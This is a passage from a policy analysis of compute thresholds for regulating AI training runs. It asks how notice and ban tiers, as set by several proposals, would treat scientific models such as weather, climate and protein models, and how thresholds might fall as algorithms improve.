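Weather models fail the first test because a more accurate forecast isn't more dangerous, even though more compute did improve forecasts in the weather scaling study until data ran short. There is therefore no sensible compute threshold for them, and the design above doesn't set one. Heim and Koessler are unsure about a threshold for biology. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to matter would cover many developers. They think a threshold could make sense for language-style models of biological sequences, but there is little research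 on how those models improve with scale.

Mixed data also causes trouble for separate thresholds. A rule based only on the majority of the data would not count any protein data in the text-and-science model, the gap that Executive Order 14110 left. Counting the compute spent on each type of data fixes this, but the inspector then needs to know the exact mixture, not just which type is most common.

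Requiring notice at a low threshold and imposing restrictions at a high one comes closest to Heim and Koessler's advice, because the less demanding requirement applies at the lower threshold. This approach also has a precedent in Miotti's treaty. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, bans systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and requires safeguards above a lower "Danger Threshold". Those safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities, are more than a notice but less than a ban.

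For the six runs, this design gives officials what they want with the least burden. They learn about the protein model early enough to ask its developer about pathogen data, while the climate group files a form and continues training. Nobody has to prove that a run is scientific unless it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and no purely scientific run on the list does.

The design works because of where its thresholds are set. Scher and colleagues also have two tiers, at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but under their draft the materials model would need approval from both governments, and four of the six runs, including the climate and protein models, would be illegal without an exception. They want the ban to start below the level at which they expect danger, with a margin for better algorithms. But lowering the threshold makes the treaty rely more on its exceptions.

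### How the threshold decides the question

The same six runs show this directly. The table below applies a rule that looks only at size.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Runs above it | How many are purely scientific |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Language | 0 of 1 |
| 10²⁵ | Language, text-and-science | 0 of 2 |
| 10²³ or 10²⁴ | Language, text-and-science, climate, protein | 2 of 4 |
| 10²² | All except weather | 3 of 5 |
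| 10²¹ | All six | 4 of 6 |

At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, size alone is nearly enough to separate scientific runs from the general-purpose runs above it. The largest purely scientific runs on the list are a hundred times smaller than the threshold, so even an eightfold overestimate, which is easy to make for GraphCast, would leave them well below it. At 10²⁵ they are only ten times smaller, so a similar error would bring them close to the threshold. At 10²³ or 10²⁴, the inspector has to find out what the run is for, because a climate model and a modest language model can take exactly the same amount of compute to train.

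How much work this creates depends on what the rule requires. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. Very few published scientific models come close to that much training compute. If a rule required notice at 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all the notices would probably concern general-purpose models, and officials could check the occasional scientific one without much trouble.

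Under a ban, law-abiding companies would stop training language models above the limit, so most of the remaining large runs would be either exempt science or violations. Developers would have more reason to lie about a run being scientific, and officials could no longer assume that such a claim was probably true. They would need full evidence from every exempt run, from start to finish, and a single mistake could defeat the purpose of the treaty.

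The threshold may also fall over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. A regulator who wanted to keep catching models of the same ability would have to lower the threshold at the same rate:

T(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

where t is the number of years from the start. On that schedule a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP reaches 10²⁵ after 2.1 years and 10²⁴ after 4.2 years. It would pass the planned AERIS run, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in just under three years, even if nobody trained a larger weather model in the meantime.

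Protein models could meet the threshold sooner, because they are growing. If the largest one starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows 3.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for recent years, the gap closes by a factor of 3 × 3.7 = 11.1 every year. A hundredfold gap then lasts

ln 100 ÷ ln 11.1 ≈ 1.9 years

This calculation is rough, and several things could delay the outcome it projects. Biological data may run short. Scher and colleagues' research restrictions are meant to slow algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise thresholds as well as to lower them, and one reason to raise them is evidence that the models in scope are harmless. The thresholds in the state laws stay fixed until somebody changes them.

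Still, a rule-maker who picks 10²⁶ FLOP today to avoid the question of science may face it within a few years. The rule-maker could prepare with little effort by asking the few scientific groups that train at 10²³ FLOP and above to start keeping hashes of their data, code and regular checkpoints now. Inspectors could then establish which field a run belonged to once the threshold had moved, without having to design the whole procedure around the first climate model that crossed it.
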